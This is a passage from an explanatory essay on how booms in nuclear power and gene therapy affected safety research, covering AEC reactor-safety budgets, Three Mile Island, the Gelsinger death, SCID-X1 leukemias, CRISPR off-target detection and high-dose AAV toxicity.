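The AEC spent about $24 million on reactor safety research in fiscal year 1963 and expected to spend $35.4 million in fiscal 1966, when the boom was just beginning. Walker reports that spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors, the kind utilities were buying, then fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. This cut of nearly a quarter, before adjusting for inflation, came just after utilities had ordered 68 reactors in three years.

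Some of the money went to the breeder, a reactor that turns common uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. Seaborg called it "a priority national goal," and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, was impatient to have it. Breeders had safety problems of their own, and Milton Shaw, the head of reactor development, cut safety research on water reactors to study them. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. The research that lost money concerned dozens of plants already under construction.

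The rest of the explanation is general austerity. The government was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programs, and in 1967 it ordered every agency to economize. Its budget office asked the AEC why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing large numbers of reactors that it considered safe. The AEC answered that many safety questions were still open. The boom had become an argument against research because every new permit looked like evidence that those questions were already settled.

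Manufacturers were unwilling to make up the difference. They tested emergency cooling and other safety systems at their own expense, so the AEC's budget understates total spending, but they thought much of the AEC's program was unnecessary. After one meeting, a member of the advisory committee's staff wrote that the manufacturers seemed to think the AEC should pay for the answers, since the AEC and its advisers had raised the questions.

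The most important experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which researchers planned to deliberately break a coolant pipe in a small reactor in Idaho. In early 1964 the AEC expected to run the main test by the winter of 1968. By early 1970 it expected the final series to start in late 1974. Money explained only part of the delay, and LOFT's own budget rose gradually. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project poorly. In 1967 the AEC changed the experiment's purpose from watching a core melt to testing emergency cooling, which meant redesigning the reactor. Shaw also insisted on strict quality standards, which Phillips thought pointless for a reactor designed to undergo an accident. The budget cuts did more damage to the smaller experiments meant to prepare for LOFT.

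Nuclear waste stays dangerous far longer than any plant operates, but no utility needed a disposal site to get a license. In 1970 the AEC announced that it would bury waste in a Kansas salt mine, before it had thoroughly studied the local rock and groundwater. The state geologist and other scientists objected and turned out to be right, and the AEC dropped the plan in 1972.

### The tests of 1970 and the hearings

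In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let its water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break.

Nobody had predicted the test result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind every plant's emergency cooling. It did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, because the model had only one cooling loop. Commercial reactors have two to four, which give the water more ways of reaching the core. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge found that fuel tubes could become brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or after 35 minutes at 1,950. Manufacturers had claimed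 that the tubes would survive temperatures up to 2,700 degrees.

The AEC was in a poor position to investigate further. Stephen Hanauer, who led an internal review, learned that the Idaho team had taken the model apart to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers working on the preparatory tests were about to lose their jobs. For the first time, Seaborg appealed to the budget office for more money for water-reactor safety, and he received $2 million. According to Walker, a senior AEC manager thought the agency needed another $30 million or $40 million.

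The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet, but the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling. Companies had to show by calculation that the fuel tubes would not get hotter than 2,300 degrees in a loss-of-coolant accident, and that no more than 1 percent of their metal would react with water or steam. To comply, a few plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida.

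Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories had doubts. William Cottrell, head of the nuclear safety program at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not believe the 2,300-degree limit would prevent brittleness in all conditions. They had seen tubes become brittle at 1,950 degrees. Some members of Hanauer's group considered the computer programs unreliable. Outside the government, the Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licenses. In December 1971 the board considering a license for the second Indian Point reactor announced that it did not have enough information to grant one.

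Emergency cooling had become an obstacle to plant approval, and it now received far more attention. To avoid repeating the same argument at every plant, the AEC held one general set of hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcripts fill more than 22,000 pages. The AEC's own experts disagreed about the criteria in front of reporters. The final rule contained what Walker and Wellock call "small but important revisions." The advisory committee had been asking for more work on emergency cooling since 1966, but the AEC did not treat it as urgent until licenses were at risk.

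### A large pipe and a small valve

The dispute centered on one hypothetical accident, in which the largest pipe in the cooling system suddenly breaks in two and water pours out of both ends. Experts regarded this as the worst case, and the AEC judged each plant's emergency cooling against it. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on safety research, objected in 1968 that "things don't break that way" and wanted researchers to study more realistic accidents. His objection has merit in hindsight, although manufacturers also maintained that their current designs needed no major research.

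Pumps built for the largest break may also be able to handle a small one. But a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to intervene and possibly make it worse, whereas a large break happens too fast for them to do much about it.

*An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) describes how the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, began with a minor fault at four in the morning on March 28, 1979. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired President Carter's commission on the accident. A pressure relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started correctly, but the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water and reduced the emergency flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

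More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Their instruments showed the water's temperature and pressure, but none directly indicated that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The Kemeny Commission agreed in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left emergency cooling on. But it also blamed poor training, confusing written procedures and the design of the control room, which it thought might reflect the concentration on large breaks. It concluded that the fundamental problems were with people, not equipment.

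An accident similar to the one at Three Mile Island began in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also turned off emergency cooling by mistake. A senior engineer at the company warned that the same error could be very serious under other conditions, and urged it to send operators clear instructions. The company had still not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months after his warning.

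The licensing rules explain more of this than a shortage of research money does. Money can't explain much, because the engineer had already identified the danger and the Commission believed that a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have helped significantly. Under the licensing rules, applicants had to analyze accidents caused by a single failure, but not two independent failures at once, as happened at Three Mile Island. Most requirements did not apply to equipment outside the category "safety-related," even if it could affect safety. If regulators labeled a problem "generic," meaning that many plants shared it, no single plant had to solve it before receiving a license. The Kemeny Commission found that companies faced so many regulations that they concentrated on meeting them instead of on safety in general.

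The earlier emphasis on equipment did have benefits. The containment held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Careful studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer around the plant that researchers could attribute to the accident.

### After Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, now turned to small failures and the operators who handle them. Walker and Wellock describe a series of studies of small breaks and more research on damaged fuel, hydrogen and the release of radioactive material. The NRC also opened an office to look for patterns in reports from working plants, because similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and nobody had connected the reports. It set stricter requirements for training and testing operators, encouraged the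 use of simulators, and decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant.

By then the boom was over, and utilities ordered no new reactors in the years after 1978. The accident, not new investment, prompted this work. It also made the problem a temporary obstacle to approval, since the NRC issued no operating licenses until February 1980.

### Separating the boom from the AEC

The AEC was enthusiastic about the breeder before the boom began. In 1956 it allowed a group of utilities to build one, the Fermi plant in Michigan, despite grave reservations from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. (Part of the fuel melted in October 1966, after two pieces of metal that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant.) An agency with these priorities might have cut water-reactor research even if orders had stayed low, especially under presidents who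 were trying to save money.

The boom made emergency cooling so important because it brought larger reactors. If reactors had stayed small, experts could have gone on relying on containment. The boom also gave regulators far more plants to review and put them under constant pressure to hurry. But the new capital went into building plants, while public research and inspections depended on federal budgets that did not grow with the number of orders. The need for safety work therefore rose much faster than the amount of work done. The breeder reactor program and the budget office took money away from safety research, but there is little sign that the boom did, so this is not quite a case of crowding out.

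Congress split the AEC to separate regulation from promotion, but the new regulator, the NRC, did not change enough in the four years before Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitudes survived among key officials, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The neglect of operators and small leaks thus continued after the boom had peaked and the formal conflict of interest had ended. This suggests that it came from habits and licensing rules formed earlier, though the boom may have helped entrench them, since regulators were reluctant to apply new standards to plants they had already licensed.

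Some statistical evidence suggests that the split helped anyway. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors by how long regulators spent reviewing their operating licenses. Reviews that lasted 1 percent longer were associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reportable safety events per month, and the result held up under many statistical controls. The study interprets this as a sign that breaking up the old arrangement made plants safer. Reactors with longer reviews may have differed in other ways, and a count of reportable events is a poor measure of meltdown risk. But if the estimate is right, the slow reviews that the industry most wanted to avoid did some good. In 1965 an AEC panel made up almost entirely of industry employees and consultants had proposed cutting the wait for a construction permit from at least a year to about six months.

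## Gene therapy: the first boom, the deaths and the lean years, 1990 to 2012

Nuclear safety research depended largely on the AEC's decisions, but no single body had that role in gene therapy. In the 1990s many university teams and small companies designed their own treatments and did much of the safety work on them, with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and, increasingly, from investors. An immune reaction to the treatment killed one young man within four days, and several children developed leukemia years after doctors had repaired their immune systems. Because the leukemia appeared so late, researchers in a hurry had less reason to work on it than on immune reactions.

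### How a virus carries a gene

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, such as a working copy of a gene the patient was born without. Viruses are good at getting into cells, so researchers usually replace some or all of a virus's genes with the gene they want to deliver. The altered virus is called a vector.

Early trials relied mainly on two kinds of virus. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's chromosomes, so the cell's descendants inherit them. This made retroviruses suitable for lasting cures, but nobody could choose where the new gene would land. Doctors usually took blood or bone marrow cells out of the patient, exposed them to the retrovirus and put them back. Adenoviruses, which often cause colds, can also enter cells that are not dividing, and doctors could put them straight into the lungs or liver. Their genes mostly stay outside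 the chromosomes, but the immune system reacts strongly to them.

### Investors and the 1995 review

The first patients received gene-modified cells at the NIH in 1990. By June 1995 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had approved 106 trials, and 597 people had taken part. By February 2000 there were 372 registered American trials with more than 4,000 patients. The number of new trials worldwide reached 117 in 1999, according to *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017).

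By 1995, the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy, and companies were spending more. Between the 1980s and the early 2010s, gene therapy companies raised over $4.3 billion, most of it for delivery methods that were still at an early stage. In one such deal in 1995, the biotechnology company Biogen agreed to put $35 million over five years into Genovo, a Philadelphia start-up with one full-time employee (Craig, *Biogen Jumps Into Gene Therapy*).

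That year the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel of scientists whether the agency was investing in gene therapy wisely. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, its chairs, Orkin and Motulsky (1995), reported that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. Every available vector had shortcomings, and researchers did not understand well enough how vectors interacted with the body. Eager to start trials, they had neglected basic studies of the diseases they hoped to cure. Scientists and their sponsors had also oversold their results. The panel thought the field was at risk if companies used premature trials and uncritical reports to attract investment.

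The panel considered the NIH's spending on the field appropriate and saw no sign that a lack of funds was holding back trials. It wanted research to shift toward vectors, animal models and the biology of disease. Many of the NIH's own laboratories were using similar, inadequate vectors, each adapting them to the organ its institute studied.

This is good evidence that the rush to start trials drew attention away from basic research, though the panel relied on expert judgment and did not count projects. Much of the neglected research was also aimed at making gene therapy work rather than making it safe. Company money had some good effects too. Several firms were developing better vectors, and many university trials used clinical-grade vectors made by industry, which could cost $100,000 or more. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* records that some industry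 researchers resented the panel's criticism.

The panel had also identified both dangers that later harmed patients. High doses of adenovirus had already caused severe inflammation in people with cystic fibrosis. Large, repeated doses of retrovirus could in theory cause leukemia, and only years of follow-up would show whether they did.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

People with ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency lack a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Complete deficiency usually kills in infancy. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona, had a partial deficiency that he controlled with diet and drugs, although it had put him in a coma in December 1998. In 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, in which researchers used an adenovirus to carry a working OTC gene into the liver. The trial tested safety, so the researchers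 did not expect participants to benefit. They gave successive groups higher doses, from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight.

Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* reports that on September 13, 1999, Gelsinger received the highest dose, 38 trillion virus particles, through a tube into the artery that supplies the liver. About 18 hours later he was jaundiced and his mental state had changed. His immune system then reacted so severely that clots formed throughout his bloodstream and his lungs and other organs failed. He died on September 17, 98 hours after the infusion. An NIH inquiry concluded that the dose had probably saturated the liver and spilled into the rest of the body. The virus could not multiply, but its protein shell probably helped provoke the immune reaction.

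The researchers had seen several warning signs. Some monkeys given about 15 times Gelsinger's dose per kilogram had died with the same clotting disorder and liver failure. Monkeys given a dose like his had only minor liver damage, so the animal results were worrying but did not clearly predict his death.

The trial's own patients provided a more direct warning. The trial's rules required the researchers to halt it if any participant had a severe toxic reaction. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such trials, later accused the trial's sponsor, James Wilson, of continuing after two participants had severe liver reactions. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) also accuses him of telling the university's ethics board, a month before Gelsinger's infusion, that the treatment had caused no significant toxicity.

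Gelsinger should not have received the infusion that day, because his liver was working less well than the rules required. Wilson had also agreed with the FDA that only the third patient in each dose group could be a man, since men with the disease may be more fragile, but Gelsinger was the second patient in his group. The consent form did not mention the sick monkeys.

The researchers had also promised to test participants' immune cells before and after treatment, but had not analyzed the samples by the time the trial ended. Wilson blamed a lack of funds and staff. By 1999 his institute was receiving more than $4 million a year from Genovo, so investors' money could go to a laboratory without funding all of its safety tests. It is unclear whether this test would have saved Gelsinger, because it measured a different part of the immune response from the one that overwhelmed him.

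In 1992 Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries. He and his family owned 30 percent of it in nonvoting stock, and the university owned 3.2 percent. When the university's conflict-of-interest committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995, its members asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research that might enrich him. A draft of the minutes included the question of how the university could avoid liability if a patient died. The committee let Wilson keep his stake but barred him from the company's scientific advisory board. The consent form disclosed that he, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in the trial's success, but not how large it was.

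Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, and no published evidence ties a particular decision to his stock. Scientific ambition could have produced the same mistakes. The structural biologists who rushed their protein structures, for example, were competing for credit rather than profit.

In January 2000 the FDA stopped all trials at Wilson's institute. Under the civil settlements described in *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2005), the university paid $517,496, a partner hospital paid $514,622, and Wilson agreed not to sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

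Gelsinger's death also revealed how much safety information researchers had kept to themselves. After the NIH and the FDA reminded them of their duty to report serious problems in gene therapy trials, the NIH received nearly 700 reports, some of them about earlier deaths. Many of these patients were already gravely ill, so the vectors may not have caused their deaths, but regulators could not look for patterns in cases that had not been reported to them. The accident and the investigation, rather than the boom, led to more safety work. The two agencies increased inspections and in 2004 opened a shared database for such reports. The office that staffed the university's ethics boards grew from 5 full-time employees in 1998 to 23 in 2005.

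### Leukemia in children whose treatment had worked

Boys with an inherited disease called SCID-X1 lack a gene that immune cells need in order to develop, so ordinary infections can kill them. In 1999 doctors in Paris began taking bone marrow cells from such children, adding the missing gene with a retrovirus, and returning the cells. According to *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy*, the treatment almost fully restored the immune systems of nine of the eleven children. Four of those nine developed leukemia three to six years after treatment, and so did one child in a similar British trial. One of the five died. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* mentions a sixth case, fifteen years later.

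The leukemias began with the place where the new gene landed.

1. A retrovirus has control sequences at both ends, including enhancers, which make a cell read nearby genes more often. The vectors in these trials still had them.
2. In each treated cell, the vector inserted itself at a different place in the chromosomes.
3. In a few cells it landed in or near a gene called *LMO2*, which can cause leukemia when it is active in the wrong cells. The enhancer switched *LMO2* on without damaging the gene's own code.
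4. Those cells multiplied. Over the following years some of their descendants acquired further mutations and became cancerous.

Four of the five early leukemias involved *LMO2*. The therapeutic gene, *IL2RG*, may also have contributed, since it helps immune cells grow. *LMO2 and IL2RG synergize in thymocytes to mimic the evolution of SCID-X1* (Ruggero, Al-Assar and colleagues, 2016) described this as an open question and presented evidence from mice that the two genes act together.

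In January 2003, after learning of the second French case, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, which made a delayed harm a barrier to approval. It eased the ban in April, after its advisers discussed which safeguards would let trials for life-threatening diseases continue.

### Who paid for safer vectors

Investors stayed in gene therapy for a time after Gelsinger died. In August 2000 Targeted Genetics, a Seattle company, agreed to buy Genovo for stock worth $67 million, and Seachrist reported that the buyer's share price rose 34 percent the next day. Wilson's portion of the stock was worth about $13.5 million on paper but later lost much of its value.

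Investors lost interest as cures failed to appear and the leukemia cases followed. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* reports that large companies came to see gene therapy as "always five years away, year after year." Antibody drugs progressed smoothly while gene therapy was still recovering from its clinical setbacks (Kapoor, Klueter and Wilson, 2017; Wilson had led the Pennsylvania institute), so a general slump in biotechnology can't explain all of the lost interest.

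The number of new trials reached 120 in 2008, then fell again between 2009 and 2012. Universities and hospitals did much of the work. *Clinical development of gene- and cell-based therapies* shows that academic sponsors ran most European trials of gene and cell therapies in the decade after 2004, although companies ran most of those that put a gene directly into the body.

Public laboratories and charities also paid for much of the research on insertion. The French muscular dystrophy charity AFM and public research and hospital agencies helped fund the Paris trial. In 2003 a team at the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH, mapped hundreds of places where the mouse retrovirus used in such vectors inserted itself in human cells. It tended to insert near the starts of genes, where an enhancer can do the most damage. Insertion was therefore less random than many researchers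 had assumed, and a dangerous insertion was more likely.

Vector designers responded by removing the enhancers from the ends of the virus. In 2010, doctors in Europe and the United States began using one of these "self-inactivating" vectors to treat boys with SCID-X1. None of the first nine had developed leukemia when the researchers published their results in 2014, after one to three years of follow-up, but some of the earlier leukemias had taken longer than that to appear.

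Other researchers tried to make adenoviruses less likely to provoke an immune response. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* describes how scientists removed all of the virus's own genes, which made it less toxic and left room for larger therapeutic genes. Many groups turned to adeno-associated virus, which is smaller and provokes a milder immune response at modest doses, although very high doses later proved dangerous. Glybera, a treatment for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, used this virus as its vector and in 2012 became the first gene therapy approved in the European Union.

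Safety research also suffered in the lean years. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* reports that grants for basic research, preclinical work and vector production fell sharply after the setbacks. With little preclinical data and few vectors, researchers struggled to start new trials. Public money kept some work going, including that of the National Gene Vector Laboratories, which made vectors and studied their toxicity, but it did not replace all the lost funding.

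### Could researchers have found the dangers sooner?

The boom may have delayed safer vectors. The 1995 panel had complained that trials were starting before researchers understood their vectors, and it had mentioned leukemia seven years before the first French case. Scientists had described self-inactivating retroviruses by 1986, but these were harder to produce in quantity, a problem that money and time might have solved.

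The other interpretation is that only human trials could have shown how serious the dangers were. The OTC vector restored most of the missing enzyme's activity in mice, but *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports that it reached only about 1 percent of liver cells in the Pennsylvania trial. Another participant received the same dose per kilogram as Gelsinger and had only a brief reaction. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes a later experiment in which scientists mixed the vector with blood taken from Gelsinger before his treatment. The mixture made immune cells release very large amounts of an inflammatory signal, so something in his blood may already have made him vulnerable. Even the 1995 panel supported continued human trials, partly because the cystic fibrosis patients had shown an immune response researchers had underestimated.

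Gelsinger's death fits neither interpretation very well. The trial's own rules excluded him that day, so his doctors could have kept him out without a better vector or more knowledge. Stopping the trial after the earlier liver reactions might also have saved him, but this is less certain because the FDA had let it continue with an extra patient after one of them. The boom had not led researchers to ignore immune reactions either. The designers of the Pennsylvania vector had removed more viral genes than were removed from earlier versions because they wanted to make it safer.

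The leukemias better support the view that human trials were necessary. A hospital, not a company racing to market, ran the Paris trial to try to save children with a deadly disease, and most of them benefited. Researchers also could not map insertion sites in detail until they had the human genome sequence, first published in draft in 2001. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2 Are Predictive of the Leukemias* shows that mice with similar insertions develop closely matching cancers, so animal studies might have revealed the mechanism earlier, but they could not easily have shown how often children would develop leukemia.

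Grants for vector safety fell when investors left, which suggests that the boom had not simply been taking money and people from that work. The boom had probably made it easier to put off the problem. After the bust, researchers had strong reasons to study insertion, since they had seen children develop leukemia and regulators would not let trials continue as before, but they had less grant money to do so.

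## Genome editing and high-dose gene therapy: the second boom, 2013 to 2026

Gene therapy's lean years ended when two lines of research succeeded. Treatments using adeno-associated virus (AAV), the milder virus that many groups had adopted after the first boom, began to help patients. In 2012, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier described how to use CRISPR-Cas9, a bacterial defense system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. The first companies built on CRISPR appeared in 2013.

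Most funding figures for the field come from the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry association that counts cell and tissue therapies together with gene therapies. By its count, developers raised $13.5 billion in 2018, a record at the time, according to BioPharma Dive. They raised $19.9 billion in 2020, double the 2019 figure, and $22.7 billion in 2021. The 2021 total was more than three times the 2017 total, according to Citeline's *Gene Editing Excels As Regenerative Medicine Reaches Record Investments*. It was also about five times what gene therapy companies had raised between the 1980s and the early 2010s, though the older figure leaves out cell therapies and neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

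By 2025 the total had fallen by half, to $11.1 billion, according to PharmaSource's *State of Cell & Gene Therapy 2026* (2026). ISCT's *Tracking Investment in CGT* (2026), which uses a different count, reports $16.6 billion in acquisitions and private funding rounds in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But almost $14 billion of that came from acquisitions, which pay a company's old shareholders and do not by themselves add to research. Private funding rounds held steady at about $1 billion a quarter, then rose to $1.65 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

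### Cutting DNA in the wrong place

In CRISPR-Cas9 editing, a guide molecule leads a protein, Cas9, to a matching stretch of about 20 DNA letters, which Cas9 cuts. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which can switch a gene off. But Cas9 also cuts some places that only partly match the guide. These off-target cuts could disable a gene that prevents cancer or join pieces of two different chromosomes. Even rare errors matter because doctors edit many cells at once. If a treatment edits 100 million cells and an error happens in one cell in a thousand, 100,000 cells carry it.

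Researchers first looked for off-target cuts with computer programs that searched the genome for sequences resembling the target. These programs could find only the kinds of resemblance their designers had thought of. *GUIDE-seq enables genome-wide profiling of off-target cleavage by CRISPR-Cas nucleases* (Tsai, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that does not require guessing where to look.

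1. Researchers put Cas9, the guide and many copies of a short DNA tag into living human cells.
2. Wherever Cas9 cuts a chromosome, the cell's repair machinery sometimes seals a tag into the break.
3. The researchers extract the DNA, break it into random fragments and copy only the fragments that contain a tag.
4. They read the DNA on both sides of each tag and find the same sequence on a map of the human genome, which locates the cut to within a few letters.

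Tsai and colleagues tested ten guides this way. One produced no detectable off-target cuts, while another led to cuts at more than 150 unintended sites. Two widely used computer programs had missed most of these sites. The method could detect errors as rare as about one cell in a thousand, and deeper sequencing would find rarer ones. The NIH and the US Army provided most of the money, although the laboratory's head, Keith Joung, had helped found Editas Medicine, one of the first CRISPR companies.

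Companies then paid to use such methods on their own products because they could not get approval without them. In 2024 the FDA advised developers to combine several detection methods, starting with computer predictions and then running laboratory tests, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Off-target cutting also dominated the FDA's October 2023 advisory meeting on the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. Because people's genomes differ, a patient may have an off-target site that the standard genome map lacks, so the advisers discussed whether the developers had searched enough people's DNA. The FDA approved the treatment that December.

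In April 2026 the FDA published a more detailed draft, *Safety Assessment of Genome Editing in Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), which advises developers on using sequencing to check for unintended edits before they begin trials. A company that already runs these tests loses little if its competitors must run them too. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Industry wants more clarity on NGS for assessing gene therapy safety* that drug companies largely endorsed the draft and mostly asked for clarifications.

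Investors gave companies another reason to care about unintended mutations. In May 2017 a short paper in *Nature Methods* described two mice whose blindness researchers had cured with CRISPR. Keown (2017), in *CRISPR, Editas Medicine and Intellia Fall as Scientific Paper Warns*, reports that the mice had more than 1,500 small mutations and over 100 larger ones, none of which computer programs had predicted. On the day of publication, shares fell 12 percent at Editas, 14.2 percent at Intellia Therapeutics and 5.3 percent at CRISPR Therapeutics, according to BioCentury's *CRISPR feels the heat*.

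Scientists at Editas and Intellia wrote to the journal within weeks. They objected that the study had only one control mouse and that nobody had sequenced the parents, so the mutations might have been inherited (Retraction Watch, *Journal alerts readers to “technical criticism” of CRISPR study*, 2017). The study's researchers reversed their conclusion in a follow-up analysis, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2018. Four of the coauthors disagreed with the retraction, according to The Scientist's *Scientists Reverse Their Controversial Findings of CRISPR's Off-Target Effects*. The companies had a commercial motive for their criticism, but they also had the expertise to find the error quickly. They saw no need to change their own safety tests.

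### Damage at the right place

Four months after the retraction, another paper reported damage that was real. Michael Kosicki, a geneticist at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in England, had been using CRISPR to study gene activity when he noticed that Cas9 had cut where it should, but some cells had lost thousands of letters of DNA around the cut. Kosicki, Tomberg and Bradley (2018), *Repair of double-strand breaks induced by CRISPR–Cas9 leads to large deletions*, showed that this happened with several targets and in both mouse and human cells. In one experiment, 21 percent of the edited cells had deletions of 250 to 6,000 letters, as Begley (2018) reported in *CRISPR causes significantly greater DNA damage than previously thought, study finds*.

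The usual test for checking an edit missed these deletions. "You find what you look for," Allan Bradley, the team's leader, told Begley. In that test, researchers use PCR to copy the DNA around the edit, which requires a short attachment site on either side. If a deletion removes one of those sites, PCR copies nothing from that chromosome, and the results show only the small, expected changes in the remaining DNA.

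The Wellcome Trust, a charity, funded the research, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Genome damage from CRISPR/Cas9 gene editing higher than thought* (2018). BioCentury's *On-target mutations latest worry for CRISPR stocks* reports that the three CRISPR companies lost more than $530 million in market value on the day of publication. Editas called the possibility interesting but not a specific problem for its medicines. Intellia replied that it already looked for damage tens of thousands of letters from the cut and had seen no edited cells turn cancerous. So at least one company had looked further than the standard test required. But share prices fell, as they had after the mistaken paper, which gave companies little reason to look for new kinds of damage and publish what they found.

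Regulators have since made the problem harder to overlook. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance covers changes at the intended editing site and includes a section on whether chromosomes remain intact (Big Molecule Watch, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Safety Testing for Gene Editing Therapies*, 2026).

### High doses of virus

AAV reaches the liver fairly easily, and doses of 1 trillion to 10 trillion copies of the virus's genetic material per kilogram of body weight are often enough. Reaching muscles or the spinal cord through the bloodstream takes 10 to 100 times as much. In the first trial of such a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that usually kills severely affected infants, many of the 15 babies improved remarkably. Four had raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, but no symptoms.

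In January 2018, Hinderer, Katz and colleagues, in *Severe Toxicity in Nonhuman Primates and Piglets Following High-Dose Intravenous Administration*, reported giving a closely related virus to three young monkeys and three piglets. The dose, 200 trillion copies per kilogram, matched the highest dose in the infant trial, according to *Of rAAV and Men*. One monkey developed liver failure and shock, and the researchers killed it on the fourth day. The other two recovered from milder liver damage. All three piglets lost coordination within two weeks because the treatment had damaged their sensory nerve cells, and the researchers killed them too. The study was small, but another recent study had found a similar reaction in a monkey given a different version of the virus. Hinderer and colleagues concluded that the danger might come from high doses of AAV in general.

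The laboratory belonged to James Wilson, who had sponsored the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died. BioCentury's *Wilson discloses fatal animal liver, neuron toxicities with AAVs* (2018) reports that he had recently left the scientific advisory board of Solid Biosciences, which was preparing a high-dose trial, over concerns about such doses. He still owned stock in Solid, so his warning could cost him money. Shares in several leading biotechnology companies fell on the news, according to Daley's *Severe Toxicity Reported in High-Dose AAV Gene Therapy in Animals*.

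Trials continued under closer monitoring. In 2018 and 2019 several high-dose trials reported patients with low platelet counts, kidney damage and an overactive immune response, and regulators paused the trials. *Gene Therapy for Neuronopathic Mucopolysaccharidoses* reports that these patients recovered fully after treatment with steroids and, in severe cases, a drug that blocks part of the immune system.

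The deaths occurred in a trial for X-linked myotubular myopathy, an inherited muscle disease that, without intervention, kills more than half of affected boys before 18 months of age. Audentes, which the drugmaker Astellas bought in 2020, treated 24 boys who depended on ventilators. Seven received about 130 trillion copies per kilogram and 17 received about 300 trillion. Three of the 17 died in 2020. *Systematic review and meta-analysis determining the benefits of in vivo genetic therapy* reports that the first two each received more than 4,000 trillion copies in total. Both died of sepsis, but *Delivery of Adeno-Associated Virus Vectors to the Central Nervous System* reports severe liver injury in every boy who died. The disease can also damage the liver, which may have made these patients more vulnerable.

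Audentes had run animal tests. Infant monkeys had received the same virus at 800 trillion copies per kilogram without liver trouble, and Hinderer and colleagues had cited this as a good example of how monkey studies could guide a trial. But the monkeys, unlike the patients, were healthy. Results also varied between species and between versions of the virus. In a later study, *Biodistribution and Tolerability of AAV-PHP.B-CBh-SMN1 in Wistar Han Rats and Cynomolgus Macaques*, a monkey died after only 50 trillion copies per kilogram, while rats that received up to twice that dose had no liver injury.

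In September 2021 the FDA asked its outside advisers what to do about AAV's dangers, including liver damage, nerve damage and a possible long-term risk of cancer. The advisers wanted better animal studies and closer monitoring, but did not support a single dose limit for all products. A limit would have been hard to set, since the treatments differ and some of the diseases are fatal. Within days of the meeting, a fourth boy in the myotubular myopathy trial, who had received the lower dose, died.

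### The Sarepta deaths

Duchenne muscular dystrophy gradually destroys boys' muscles, and most lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' AAV treatment for the disease, uses a dose of 133 trillion copies per kilogram. In June 2024 the FDA extended approval to boys who could no longer walk, although agency reviewers doubted the evidence that it helped. These boys are usually older and heavier, so they receive more virus in total. A child of 15 kilograms receives about 2,000 trillion copies, and a teenager of 50 kilograms about 6,700 trillion.

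More than 800 people had received Elevidys by March 2025, when Sarepta announced that a 16-year-old patient had died of liver failure. A 15-year-old patient died in June. Neither patient could walk. That summer, a 51-year-old man also died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta treatment, which used the same type of virus to treat limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. Sarepta did not mention his death when it announced about 500 job cuts and a pause in most of its limb-girdle programs. The public learned of it shortly afterward, in July.

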